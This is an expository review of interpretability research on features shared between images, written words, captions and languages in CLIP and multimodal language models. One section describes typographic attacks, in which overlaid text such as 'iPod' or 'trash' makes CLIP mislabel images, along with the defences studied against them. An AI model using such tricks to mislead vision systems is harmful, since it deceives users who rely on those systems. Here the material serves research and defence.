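Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the image encoders of four CLIP models. They concentrated on the last layer of filters in a mid-sized ResNet, a type of network that slides small filters across a picture. For each unit (artificial neuron) in that layer, they collected the pictures that activated it most and generated others that activated it even more. They also made images of English words and recorded which ones activated the unit most.

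The Spider-Man unit responds to people in the costume, to comics, to spiders and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with a unit in an older vision network, Inception v1, that responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings of faces or to text. Another CLIP unit responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Others respond to seasons, emotions, regions of the world or particular people.

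Striking examples might be rare, so the researchers also examined a sample of 50 units from this layer. They judged 76 per cent interpretable, with an uncertainty range of 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and 6 per cent remained unexplained. These figures don't measure how many units respond to both pictures and words.

The most careful study of a single unit looked at one for Donald Trump, the only person with a unit in every CLIP model the researchers examined. They collected about 650 pictures that activated the unit to different degrees and labelled them by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90 per cent of the pictures that activated the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated it more weakly. This method shows what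 a strong response means, but not how often the unit fails to respond to a picture of Trump.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of units for related subjects. For example, the Trump unit helps to represent Pence. CLIP also represents emotions with combinations of units, and the one that best matches the sentence "I feel jealous" includes a unit for success and one for grumpiness. To check these combinations, the researchers raised the activation of the most important unit in each while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. So at least some of these units affect CLIP's output as well as responding to what is in the picture.

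### Words as pixels

The Spider-Man unit is in CLIP's image encoder, which takes only pixels as input. The encoder therefore receives the written word "spider" through the same channel and in the same format as a photograph. Typed text goes into the text encoder. Goh and colleagues focused less on the match between the two encoders because CLIP is trained directly to produce it.

If a modality is a kind of input with its own encoding, the Spider-Man unit responds to only one, and a theorist of grounded cognition could call it an elaborate visual detector. Others would reasonably count writing as a second modality. The letters of "spider" look nothing like a man in a red and blue suit, so visual resemblance can't explain why the unit responds to both. Researchers studying human neurons could avoid this dispute by using spoken names, but CLIP's image encoder can't take in sound.

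One CLIP unit for positive feelings responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training text to English. But Goh and colleagues could not find any case where CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Images of Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activated units for the corresponding regions and nothing more specific. The shared-statistics reading predicts this, because English captions would seldom help a network learn what a Chinese word means. However, this failure is weak evidence against an amodal symbol, since a person who has the concept of gratitude also can't read the Chinese word for it without learning Chinese.

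Spelling is a bigger problem for the claim that these units represent amodal concepts, because a symbol for a country should not depend on how people spell the country's name. When CLIP processes images of words, the words that produce activity most similar to that for "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". In an earlier system that learned from text, the nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and other countries. One CLIP unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

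Goh and colleagues noted that neuroscientists had called similar cells "concept neurons", but thought the term might lead people to read too much into the artificial neurons. They preferred to think of the units as visual versions of a *topic feature*, which responds to a group of things that tend to come up together. For example, the unit for Barack Obama also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to breakfast. This view is close to the shared-statistics reading.

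Goh and colleagues also suggested that the topic features came from language. Networks trained on text were already known to have abstract topic features. If CLIP must match pictures to captions, either the text side loses these features or the image side develops visual equivalents. They called the second outcome "inverse grounding". Vision gains abstraction from language, which is the reverse of the usual hope that words will gain meaning from perception. In Barsalou's theory, concepts develop out of perceptual experience, so CLIP would be a poor model of how that happens, even if its units turned out to be visual in format. The contrastive loss may not be essential for these features, because an earlier version of the model, trained to predict the words of captions, had similar ones.

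### A meerkat labelled "iPod"

If written words activate these units so strongly, someone could fool CLIP by adding text to an image. Goh and colleagues called this a *typographic attack*. When they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5 per cent to the label "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat".

The researchers then tested several pieces of text on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a simple classifier built on the image encoder. Adding "trash" changed less than 8 per cent of the pixels and made the classifier label 95.4 per cent of the photographs as waste containers. With "meow", it labelled 46.5 per cent as Siamese cats, and with a row of dollar signs, it labelled 36.4 per cent as piggy banks. They had found these three attacks by looking for units that were sensitive to particular text. The unit for piggy banks, for example,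 also responds to "price" and "cheap".

Anyone who understands the word "iPod" can distinguish an iPod from the word, but a unit that responds the same way to both can't. The "meow" result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the unit is a symbol, because "meow" is a word associated with cats, not a name for Siamese cats. A topic feature should respond to such a word.

The answer "iPod" is a mistake only if the task is to name the animal in the picture. A web picture with "iPod" written across it eight times probably has a caption about iPods. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspect that CLIP learned the confusion from products, signs and labels, where a thing often appears next to its name. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes it to captions that repeat the words visible in a picture, which CLIP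 can match using the written words alone.

CLIP as a whole may still be able to tell a thing from its written name, even if some of its units respond to both, because other units could carry the difference. The Halle Berry cell also responds to both, and the person it was recorded in could presumably tell the actress from her printed name. *Dyslexify* (2025) tested CLIP for this difference with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a layer's activity. The researchers printed a wrong label on each picture and trained one probe to name the object and another to name the printed word. At the final layer, the probe for the printed word was right more than 99 per cent of the time in every CLIP model they tested. Because the word never matched the object, the probe could only do this if the final layer kept the two distinct. CLIP therefore has this information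 but doesn't use it when choosing a label.

### Separating reading from seeing

Materzyńska and colleagues were the first to try to separate CLIP's responses to pictures and to written words. They began by measuring how strongly CLIP connects the two. Using only the image encoder, they matched photographs with pictures of words, such as a photograph of a playground with the word "playground" on a white background. CLIP picked the right word for 15.6 per cent of the photographs when choosing from 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.6 per cent when choosing from the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, so CLIP does connect photographs with pictures of words. But it was right for 37 and 57 per cent when the labels were typed and passed through the text encoder, so its connection between photographs and typed words is much stronger.

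CLIP's image encoder can recognise spelling without relying on a word's meaning, though familiarity helps somewhat. In one test, given a picture of a random string of letters, CLIP found the same string in typed form, among 20,000 others, 62 per cent of the time. For real words the figure was 76 per cent.

Next they looked for the part of the embedding that holds spelling. They trained a *projection*, which keeps some directions in the embedding space and discards the rest, to bring pictures of words close to the typed words while ignoring objects. It worked best with 64 dimensions out of 512. A second projection discarded spelling instead, and CLIP's accuracy at matching a pictured word to the typed word fell from 76 to 1.4 per cent. On 180 photographs of objects with wrong labels attached, its accuracy at naming the object rose from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent. The second projection also removed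 some information about objects, since accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by about six points.

Later methods are more precise. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) broke down the activity of an image encoder into 49,152 features. They compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without added text, and selected those that responded much more strongly when text was present. Adding features that pointed in similar directions brought the total to 495, about 1 per cent of all features. Setting these to zero protected against wrong labels nearly as well as the projection had, and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points.

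Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tried to find where CLIP processes written words in pictures. They used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a *vision transformer*, which cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the *class token*, gathers information from the patches, and its final state becomes the picture's embedding. *Attention heads* are small components that work in parallel, each copying its own selection of information from some tokens to others.

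For each head, the team trained a separate set of features with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a component's output instead of reconstructing its input. Some features responded to pictures that looked alike, such as Siamese cats, and others to pictures that had nothing in common except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The team scored each head on how much the pictures that activated its features resembled one another, and on how much its features depended on patches containing text. In the last fifth of the network's layers, the two scores largely agreed. Some heads processed mostly text (*lexical* heads) and others mostly objects (*semantic* heads). The team put heads that fell between the two in neither group.

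The team then stopped the lexical heads from passing information from the patches to the class token. When they chose the heads by the resemblance score, average accuracy across five CLIP models on Materzyńska's mislabelled photographs rose from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent. With the text score, it rose to 75.8 per cent. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 and 0.4 points respectively, although one model lost 2.9 points. Silencing a head only on pictures that activated it unusually strongly reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points.

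The same group found lexical heads without training any features, by testing random directions within each head (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*). They selected 15 heads in one large model. On a collection of mislabelled pictures, CLIP had chosen the written word 42 per cent of the time, and silencing these heads cut this to about 15 per cent. The heads are less likely to be a by-product of the transcoder, since the group found them with two such different methods. Some confusion remains, so CLIP must also process written words outside these heads.

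| Study | What it removed | Accuracy on mislabelled objects | Cost on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | Directions that hold spelling | 49.4% to 77.2% | About 6 points |
| Joseph and colleagues | 495 features | 54% to 79% | 0.7 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Lexical heads, chosen by resemblance score | 45.6% to 82.4% (average of five models) | 1.0 point on average |

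All three rows use Materzyńska's photographs, but the models differ, which is why the starting points do too.

### One concept or two routes

Whether these results count against a single concept depends on where the separation occurs. Some early separation is likely under any theory, because a network has to recognise letters before a word can have any effect, but it doesn't need letters to recognise a dog. If CLIP had one code for dogs with separate routes from words and photographs, cutting the reading route should remove the effect of the word "dog" without changing the response to photographs of dogs. This is more or less what happened, so the lexical heads are compatible with a shared code.

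The separation does weaken one argument for a shared code, the argument from typographic errors. CLIP could mistake a meerkat labelled "iPod" for an iPod even if no unit responded to both iPods and the word. CLIP's score for a caption is a sum over all the dimensions of the embedding. If some dimensions hold the written word and others hold the object, the first group would raise the score for "iPod", the second would raise the score for "meerkat", and the larger contribution would decide the answer. The projection results make this plausible, because they show that spelling has largely separate directions even in the finished embedding.

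Direct recordings from units are better evidence. Goh and colleagues found units that respond to both pictures and written words, and *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of unit in CLIP. Some respond to any written word, whatever its meaning or colour. Others respond to both a particular colour and its name, and some of these are in fairly early layers, where the researchers had not expected them. So CLIP seems to have both shared and separate codes for pictures and words.

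That combination fits a junction or a compressed summary better than a symbol, which should carry little trace of how it was activated. A useful test would be to silence the lexical heads and check whether a unit like Spider-Man's still responds to pictures in the same way. The studies of separation don't quite provide this test. Goh and colleagues found their units in ResNets, while Joseph's and Liu's teams worked on vision transformers and measured the final classification instead of tracking individual shared units.

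### The gap between pictures and captions

The typed text that enters CLIP through its text encoder is an undisputed second modality. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of pictures and captions occupy two completely separate regions of the sphere, whereas a single amodal code should give a picture and its caption nearly the same embedding. They called this separation the *modality gap*. For 5,000 pictures with captions, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where the greatest possible distance is 2. They found similar gaps in models that pair text with video or medical images, and in one that handles amino-acid sequences.

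Part of the explanation is that a deep network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the embeddings of two pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When Liang and colleagues started one network from 25 different sets of random weights, each set produced a different cone for the same data. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so its picture and caption embeddings are in different places before training begins.

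Training doesn't bring the two regions together, and the three-pair example suggests why it doesn't have to. The loss compares pictures only with captions, and it stays the same if all the similarities change by the same amount. Liang and colleagues also shifted the regions towards each other in a trained model and measured the loss at each distance. They concluded that contrastive training actively keeps the regions apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature.

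Others disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) sets up an ideal case without the separate starting cones or the other suspected causes, and still finds a gap. It therefore attributes the gap to the contrastive loss and prefers the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training, mismatched pairs and an imbalance of information in the training data. It also notes that in two earlier studies, narrowing the gap after training could make the model worse at its tasks. Recent work, such as *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), still describes the gap as pronounced.

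The gap is an obvious trace of modality, so it counts against the strictest version of the amodal-symbol reading. But it might not matter much, because every picture's embedding could consist of a constant part that marks it as a picture and a part for its content, and the content part could have the same form in pictures and captions. To find out, researchers have to compare the content parts of picture and caption embeddings.

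Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, did this with sparse autoencoders. They used 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from each of four models, including CLIP, and gave each feature $i$ a *modality score*:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{average strength on pictures}}{\text{average strength on pictures} + \text{average strength on captions}}$$

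A feature scores 1 if it responds only to pictures, 0 if it responds only to captions, and about 0.5 if it responds equally to both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Giving more weight to features with high average activation made the pattern even clearer. These features are also more reliable. In one model, the 512 strongest of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation. They came out nearly the same when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random weights, while the weaker features varied a great deal.

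On this evidence, a picture of a surfboard and a caption about one activate different features. The researchers explain how CLIP can still match them with a *bridge score* for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{picture}}\, z_j^{\text{caption}}\right] \, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is the average product of the two features' strengths, with feature $i$ measured on a picture and feature $j$ on its caption. It is large when the two tend to be active for matching pairs. The second is large when their directions, $d_i$ and $d_j$, are similar. A visual feature for surfboards had strong bridges to a cluster of caption features for related descriptions. This suggests that pictures and captions have separate features that correspond closely, rather than sharing a single symbol for each concept.

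However, the autoencoder itself may create some of the split. The researchers used the direction of each feature to guess whether an embedding came from a picture or a caption. For many features, the guesses were barely better than chance, although the strongest features often identified the modality well. A feature can appear to respond only to pictures even when its direction is useless for telling pictures from captions, because a sparse autoencoder keeps only the features with the highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. If captions score slightly lower than pictures on that direction, the feature may pass the threshold for pictures and miss it for captions every time, even though the same information is present in the captions.

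Newer methods support this suspicion. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an autoencoder that selects its features in successive steps. It tends to capture what is specific to pictures or captions first, and what they share afterwards. For a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah", it might select different features at first and then the same zebra feature. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learns from matching pairs and also finds more shared features. That result is less informative about CLIP, because the training encourages the autoencoder to use the same feature for both members of a pair.

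*Sparse CLIP* (2026) changed the model instead of the autoencoder. It trained a version of CLIP whose own embeddings are sparse, so no separate tool was needed to break them down. Most of the model's features responded to both pictures and captions when scored with Papadimitriou's method. Contrastive training can therefore produce features that respond to two undisputed modalities. It is less certain that the original CLIP has such features, and the best evidence so far that it does comes from the stepwise autoencoder.

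## Features shared by images and text in language models

CLIP processes pictures and typed text in two separate networks and compares their outputs. A language model that accepts images sends both through the same layers, so a single neuron or feature can respond to either, and some clearly do. It is harder to tell whether the model relies on these shared responses when it answers a question about a picture, or mostly uses separate mechanisms for pictures.

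### How an image enters a language model

To add images to a language model, engineers usually attach a vision encoder and a *projection*, which converts the encoder's output into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length as the model's text token vectors. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a simple model of this kind from CLIP's image encoder and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The encoder turns a picture into 256 vectors, one per patch, and the projection, a single linear map, converts each of them. The language model receives all 256 converted vectors just before the typed question, and its layers process them as if they were text tokens.

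Venhoff and colleagues trained the projection on 595,000 captioned images, then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They left the encoder and the language model unchanged, or *frozen*. Most developers also adjust the language model at this stage. In *early-fusion* models, such as Chameleon and Fuyu, a single network learns from images and text together from the start. Fuyu has no separate vision encoder, only a projection of the raw patches.

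These models process tokens from left to right, so an image's vectors can't depend on a question that follows it. To answer the question, the model has to copy information from the positions of the image patches to the positions of the later text. A shared representation's position in the sequence therefore matters, as well as its layer.

### A text dictionary that responds to pictures

Templeton and colleagues fitted a text dictionary to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and several of its features also respond to pictures. These include features for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions. More surprisingly, a feature for security flaws in computer code responds to pictures of people getting past security measures, and one for software backdoors responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Visual resemblance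 can't explain this match, because a hidden camera looks nothing like a line of code.

Pictures also activate many features that have little to do with their subject. To find the features specific to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers had to remove those that were also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. The bridge feature also ranked first for the word "Bridge" in the typed phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", and the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges. The two lists share only the bridge feature, so the model's full response to the photograph differs a good deal from its response to the phrase.

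The evidence about pictures consists of selected examples, while the systematic counts concern text. The researchers used a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found the features much easier to interpret. They also looked for a feature for each London borough and found one for about 60 per cent, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. Neither result shows how many features respond to both pictures and text. The method also favours shared features, because fitting a dictionary to text does not reward including directions that are active only for pictures.

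The steering tests have a similar limit. The researchers steered the transport feature as well as the bridge feature, and holding it at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Both tests changed the model's replies to typed prompts, so they don't show that the bridge feature helps the model recognise a photograph of the bridge. A strong response from the feature wouldn't show this either. In a text question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

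The bridge feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (clearly about it). Text that activated the feature strongly scored high, but scores fell as the activation weakened. One critic pointed out that in the median case where the feature is active at all, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic argued that a name based on a feature's strongest examples describes only a small part of what the feature does, and that steering at ten times the maximum activation has the same bias.

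Templeton and colleagues noted that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They suggested that a weak activation may reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, a loose connection to it, interference from other features, or a fault in the dictionary. If weak activations are noise, the feature could still be specific to the bridge, but if they reflect related subjects, as the shared-statistics reading predicts, the feature resembles the topic features in CLIP.

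### Where a picture becomes language

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, looked for the point where a model connects pictures to words. It addressed a machine version of a question William Molyneux put to the philosopher John Locke in 1688, which was whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye objects they knew only by touch. If so, people might have amodal representations of objects from birth. In 2011, neuroscientists found that newly sighted people could not do this at once, but learned to within days. The model in the 2023 study joined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, a vision network trained without any language. Both were frozen, and only a linear projection between them was trained on captioned pictures.

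The projection's output did not resemble words for what was in the picture, yet the language model could caption the picture. The researchers tested whether the projection did all the translating by turning a picture of a horse, for example, into something close to the token "horse". They found the five tokens nearest to each projected vector and used CLIP to score how well those tokens fitted the picture. The projected vectors scored 19.17 and random vectors 19.22, while nouns from human-written captions scored 27.89.

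The researchers then looked for neurons inside GPT-J that made the connection. For each neuron $k$ and each word $c$ in a caption, they calculated

$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

where $Z_k$ is the neuron's activation on the picture and $y_c$ is the model's score for the word. The result is large when the neuron is active and a change in its activity would change the score a lot. They also worked out which words each neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responded to pictures of horses and promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

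Switching off up to 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had little effect on the probability of the caption word. Switching off the same number of top-scoring neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, reduced it by an average of 80 per cent. Some reduction was likely, because the researchers had selected these neurons for their estimated effect on that word. But the neurons also responded to the relevant part of the picture more precisely than random ones in all 12 categories tested. GPT-J was frozen, so it must have acquired these neurons from text alone, and the projection learned to activate them. The tests used pictures as input and words as output, so they don't show whether the horse neuron also responds to the typed word "horse".

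Venhoff and colleagues followed the same process layer by layer. They applied dictionaries that other researchers had fitted to Gemma's text activity. Templeton and colleagues had done much the same with Claude, but Venhoff and colleagues tested every layer and used thousands of examples. In the early layers, the text dictionaries reconstructed image activity badly and needed unusually many features to do it. For 1,000 pictures, another model judged whether the labels of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. Reconstruction quality, the number of features used and the rate of label matches all settled at around layer 18 of 26. This is good evidence that pictures come to activate text features in a frozen model, and that the match takes most of the network's layers to develop.

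The two studies found the translation at different depths, but they measured different things. A few neurons can begin to promote the word "horse" many layers before text features can account for most of the activity at an image position.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that language models have a counterpart to the hub in the anterior temporal lobe. On this hypothesis, the early layers convert every kind of input into one shared space, the middle layers work in that space, and the last layers convert the result into the required output. Inputs with similar meanings should therefore be close together in the middle layers, even if one is a picture and the other a sentence.

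Their basic test compares a picture with its own caption and with an unrelated one:

$$\text{sim}\big(h_{\text{picture}},\, h_{\text{own caption}}\big) > \text{sim}\big(h_{\text{picture}},\, h_{\text{other caption}}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at a given layer and sim is cosine similarity. The inequality held on average for 1,000 pictures in LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that, unlike CLIP, were not trained to bring pictures and captions together. In SALMONN, a model that takes audio, matching sounds and labels, such as a recording of a duck and "duck quacking", were also closer than mismatched ones. The inequality is a fairly weak requirement, though, since CLIP satisfies it despite its modality gap.

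A second test uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to find the word closest to the activity there. When LLaVA was shown plain blocks of red, green, blue or black, its activity at an image patch was closest to the right colour word, out of the whole vocabulary, up to about 20 per cent of the time. The effect also occurs with computer code. When Llama 2 processes a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", its middle layers give a relatively high probability to "and", as if the list were an English sentence, and only the last layers favour the next number. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages.

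To test whether activity that resembles English words affects the answer, the researchers also changed that activity. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours, replaced the model's activity at the patches of one colour with a vector derived from the word for a third, and asked which two colours were in the image. They counted a success only when the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, because a vector that merely made the model more likely to repeat the new word might have caused it to omit the other colour. With the best choice of layer, this worked in more than 80 per cent of 48 cases. In Llama 2, a vector made from the words "start" and "end" changed how the model completed a call to a Python function in up to 67 per cent of cases. When SALMONN was given recordings of animals, vectors made from animal names shifted its answer about whether the animal was a mammal.

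In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with pictures of objects in LLaVA-Next. They built steering vectors by subtracting the average activity for one class of picture from the average for another, and added them at every image position. These vectors worked well. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. But vectors made from the names of the classes worked no better than random ones, whether they came from the model's output vocabulary or from its internal activity on the typed names. This is close to an ideal test of a shared code, because it checks whether information from text can stand in for information from a picture.

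Several differences could explain the disagreement. Chameleon learned from images and text together, while LLaVA-Next is a text model that its developers later adapted to images. Wu and colleagues used four colours, the only ones Chameleon reliably recognised, and replaced the activity in every layer from a chosen point onwards. Rajaram and colleagues used random pairs of object classes and added their vector at a single layer. Replacing the activity is a stronger intervention than adding a vector, and plain colours are among the simplest visual content, so the success with Chameleon may not extend to objects such as dogs or bridges.

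Rajaram and colleagues' explanation is that the image positions come to resemble text only after the model has largely stopped reading from them. They trained sparse autoencoders on both pictures and text at five depths, and human raters judged whether each feature in a sample had the same meaning in both. The share of such features rose with depth. But when the researchers set all activity at the image positions to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained just as coherent. Coherence is a loose measure, since a fluent description can still be wrong, but the result fits with the finding that steering also worked best in the earlier layers.

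More recent papers interpret shared features cautiously. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the strongest 1 per cent of features for pictures and text about the same ImageNet class in LLaVA 1.5. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, but the study calls this result preliminary and qualitative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that a picture feature and a text feature can have the same label but point in different directions or have different effects on the output. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) calls this problem cross-modal feature heterogeneity. Counting matching labels would therefore overstate how many features a model shares between pictures and text.

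### Shared tasks

Images and text can also share a model's representation of a task. If you give a language model a few pairs such as "Greece: Athens" and then "Italy:", it infers that the task is to name the capital. Earlier work on text found that the model compresses such a pattern into a *task vector*, its activity at the token just before the answer. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tested whether a task vector made from text also works on images.

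Researchers tested three models on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the term for an animal's young. They extracted a task vector from five text examples, then inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed a picture, with no other instruction. In Idefics2, the best of the three models, 51 per cent of the answers were right, compared with 1 per cent when the model had only the picture. A vector from the text-only model Idefics2 was based on did about as well, at 52 per cent. The task representation therefore formed during training on text and survived the later training on images.

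The model's activity just before the answer went through similar stages across the layers for text and picture examples. In about the first half of the layers, it was closest to the punctuation mark at that position. In the next 40 per cent it was closest to a word that summarises the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals or "currency" for currencies, and in the last 10 per cent to the answer itself. In the middle stage, the task vectors grouped by task, whether the examples were pictures or text. At the same layer, the model's activity on the pictures and words in those examples still grouped by modality. So Idefics2 can represent "give the capital" in the same way for pictures and text without representing Greece's flag and its name in the same way.

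A model can form a shared task vector without using it. When Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 text examples in an ordinary prompt, followed by a picture, it was right only 18 per cent of the time and tended to describe the picture instead. It had formed the task vector from the examples, and inserting the vector by hand made the model apply it. The failure isn't general, since on three tasks from a standard set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 63 per cent with ordinary prompting and 69 per cent with the vector inserted.

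### Separate circuits for the same task

The most direct evidence of separate processing comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They wanted to know why models do worse on a question about a picture than on the same question about a text. They wrote five tasks in two versions each:

| Task | Text version | Picture version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of objects | A picture of the objects |
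| Arithmetic | A typed sum | The same sum written in an image |
| Spatial order | A description of coloured objects | A picture of the scene |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph of them |
| Sentiment | A caption | The picture it describes |

The picture in the arithmetic task contains only writing, so one could argue that the two versions differ in how they enter the model rather than in modality. This objection does not apply to the other four tasks.

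For each version, the researchers looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of components that could maintain most of the model's preference for the right answer. The components were neurons and attention heads at particular positions. The researchers estimated how much each one affected the answer, kept the most important, and replaced the activity of the rest with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. They accepted a circuit if it preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference. On average, the text circuits contained 7 per cent of the components and the picture circuits 15 per cent.

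They then divided the number of components in both circuits by the number in either one. Two large circuits overlap somewhat by chance, so they corrected this ratio, $O$, using random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{O - O_{\text{random}}}{1 - O_{\text{random}}}$$

The score is 0 when two circuits overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. The average across Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3 was 0.18. Overlap was close to 0 at the positions of the picture or text, even though the researchers ignored exact positions there and counted any component that both circuits used. It was 0.12 at the positions of the question, where the input was nearly the same in both versions, and 0.38 at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Gemma 3 learned from pictures and text together, so the separation isn't just a result of adding vision to a model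 already trained on text.

However, separate components can do the same job. The researchers swapped parts of the circuits for the picture and text tasks, so that each task used components from the other's circuit. Performance hardly changed when they swapped the components that processed the question or those that produced the answer, but it fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that processed the picture or text itself.

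This makes the low overlap easier to reconcile with shared features. Many neurons can add to the same feature in the residual stream. If one set of neurons adds "three bananas" to the stream after a picture and another set does so after a list, the circuits will look separate even though later layers receive the same feature. The exchanges don't prove that this happens, but they would be hard to explain if the model handled the question in incompatible ways for pictures and text.

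Like Rajaram and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that activity at the image positions becomes more similar to text activity in deeper layers, but mostly after the model has moved the information elsewhere. To test whether this delay matters, they ran each picture through the model twice. They recorded the activity at the image positions in a late layer on the first run, then inserted it at the same positions in an early layer on the second, so that later layers could use the more text-like version from the start. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

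Part of the gain could come from giving the input more processing, or from choosing the best pair of layers for each case, so the researchers did the same with the text versions. The gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases. The resemblance to text therefore seems to help, but it normally comes too late to help fully. The gains were uneven. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, but no model improved by more than 2.4 points on factual recall, the task most like recognising the Golden Gate Bridge.

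### Which shared representations the model uses

Whether images and text share a representation depends on the token position as much as on the layer. At the image positions, the early layers have little in common with text, and the model gets most of its information about the image from these layers. The later layers at those positions are much more like text, but the model makes little use of them. By then, information from the image has reached the question tokens and the last position, where the processing of images and text is largely interchangeable and task vectors from text also work on images.

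The model therefore uses shared representations to produce its answer, but mainly after separate components have extracted the picture's content. Frozen models are a partial exception. GPT-J had no neurons for pictures, so its captions had to depend on neurons trained on text, some of them in fairly early layers. Models trained on pictures can develop separate components, and the three that Nikankin and colleagues examined did.

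The evidence that models use shared representations is stronger for tasks than for particular things. Inserting a representation of the task of naming a capital reliably changes what a model does with a picture. The best evidence for a shared representation of a picture's content comes from colours in one model, and a similar test with objects failed in another. Switching off the Golden Gate feature while the model answers a question about a photograph of the bridge would show whether the model uses the feature to recognise the bridge. If the answer stayed the same, the feature would be a by-product of recognition.

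## Features shared across languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to sentences in seven languages and to photographs. A multilingual model could contain a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude", as Anthropic puts it, or one core that serves every language. Most of the evidence favours a core, and it is stronger than the evidence that pictures and text share a code. In several experiments, researchers replaced part of a model's activity with activity from a prompt in another language, and the model still gave a sensible answer in the right language. However, typed English, French and Chinese all belong to one modality, text, so a code they share might not help a model recognise a photograph.

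### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it an unfinished sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each time, the model answered with the word for "large" or "big" in the same language.

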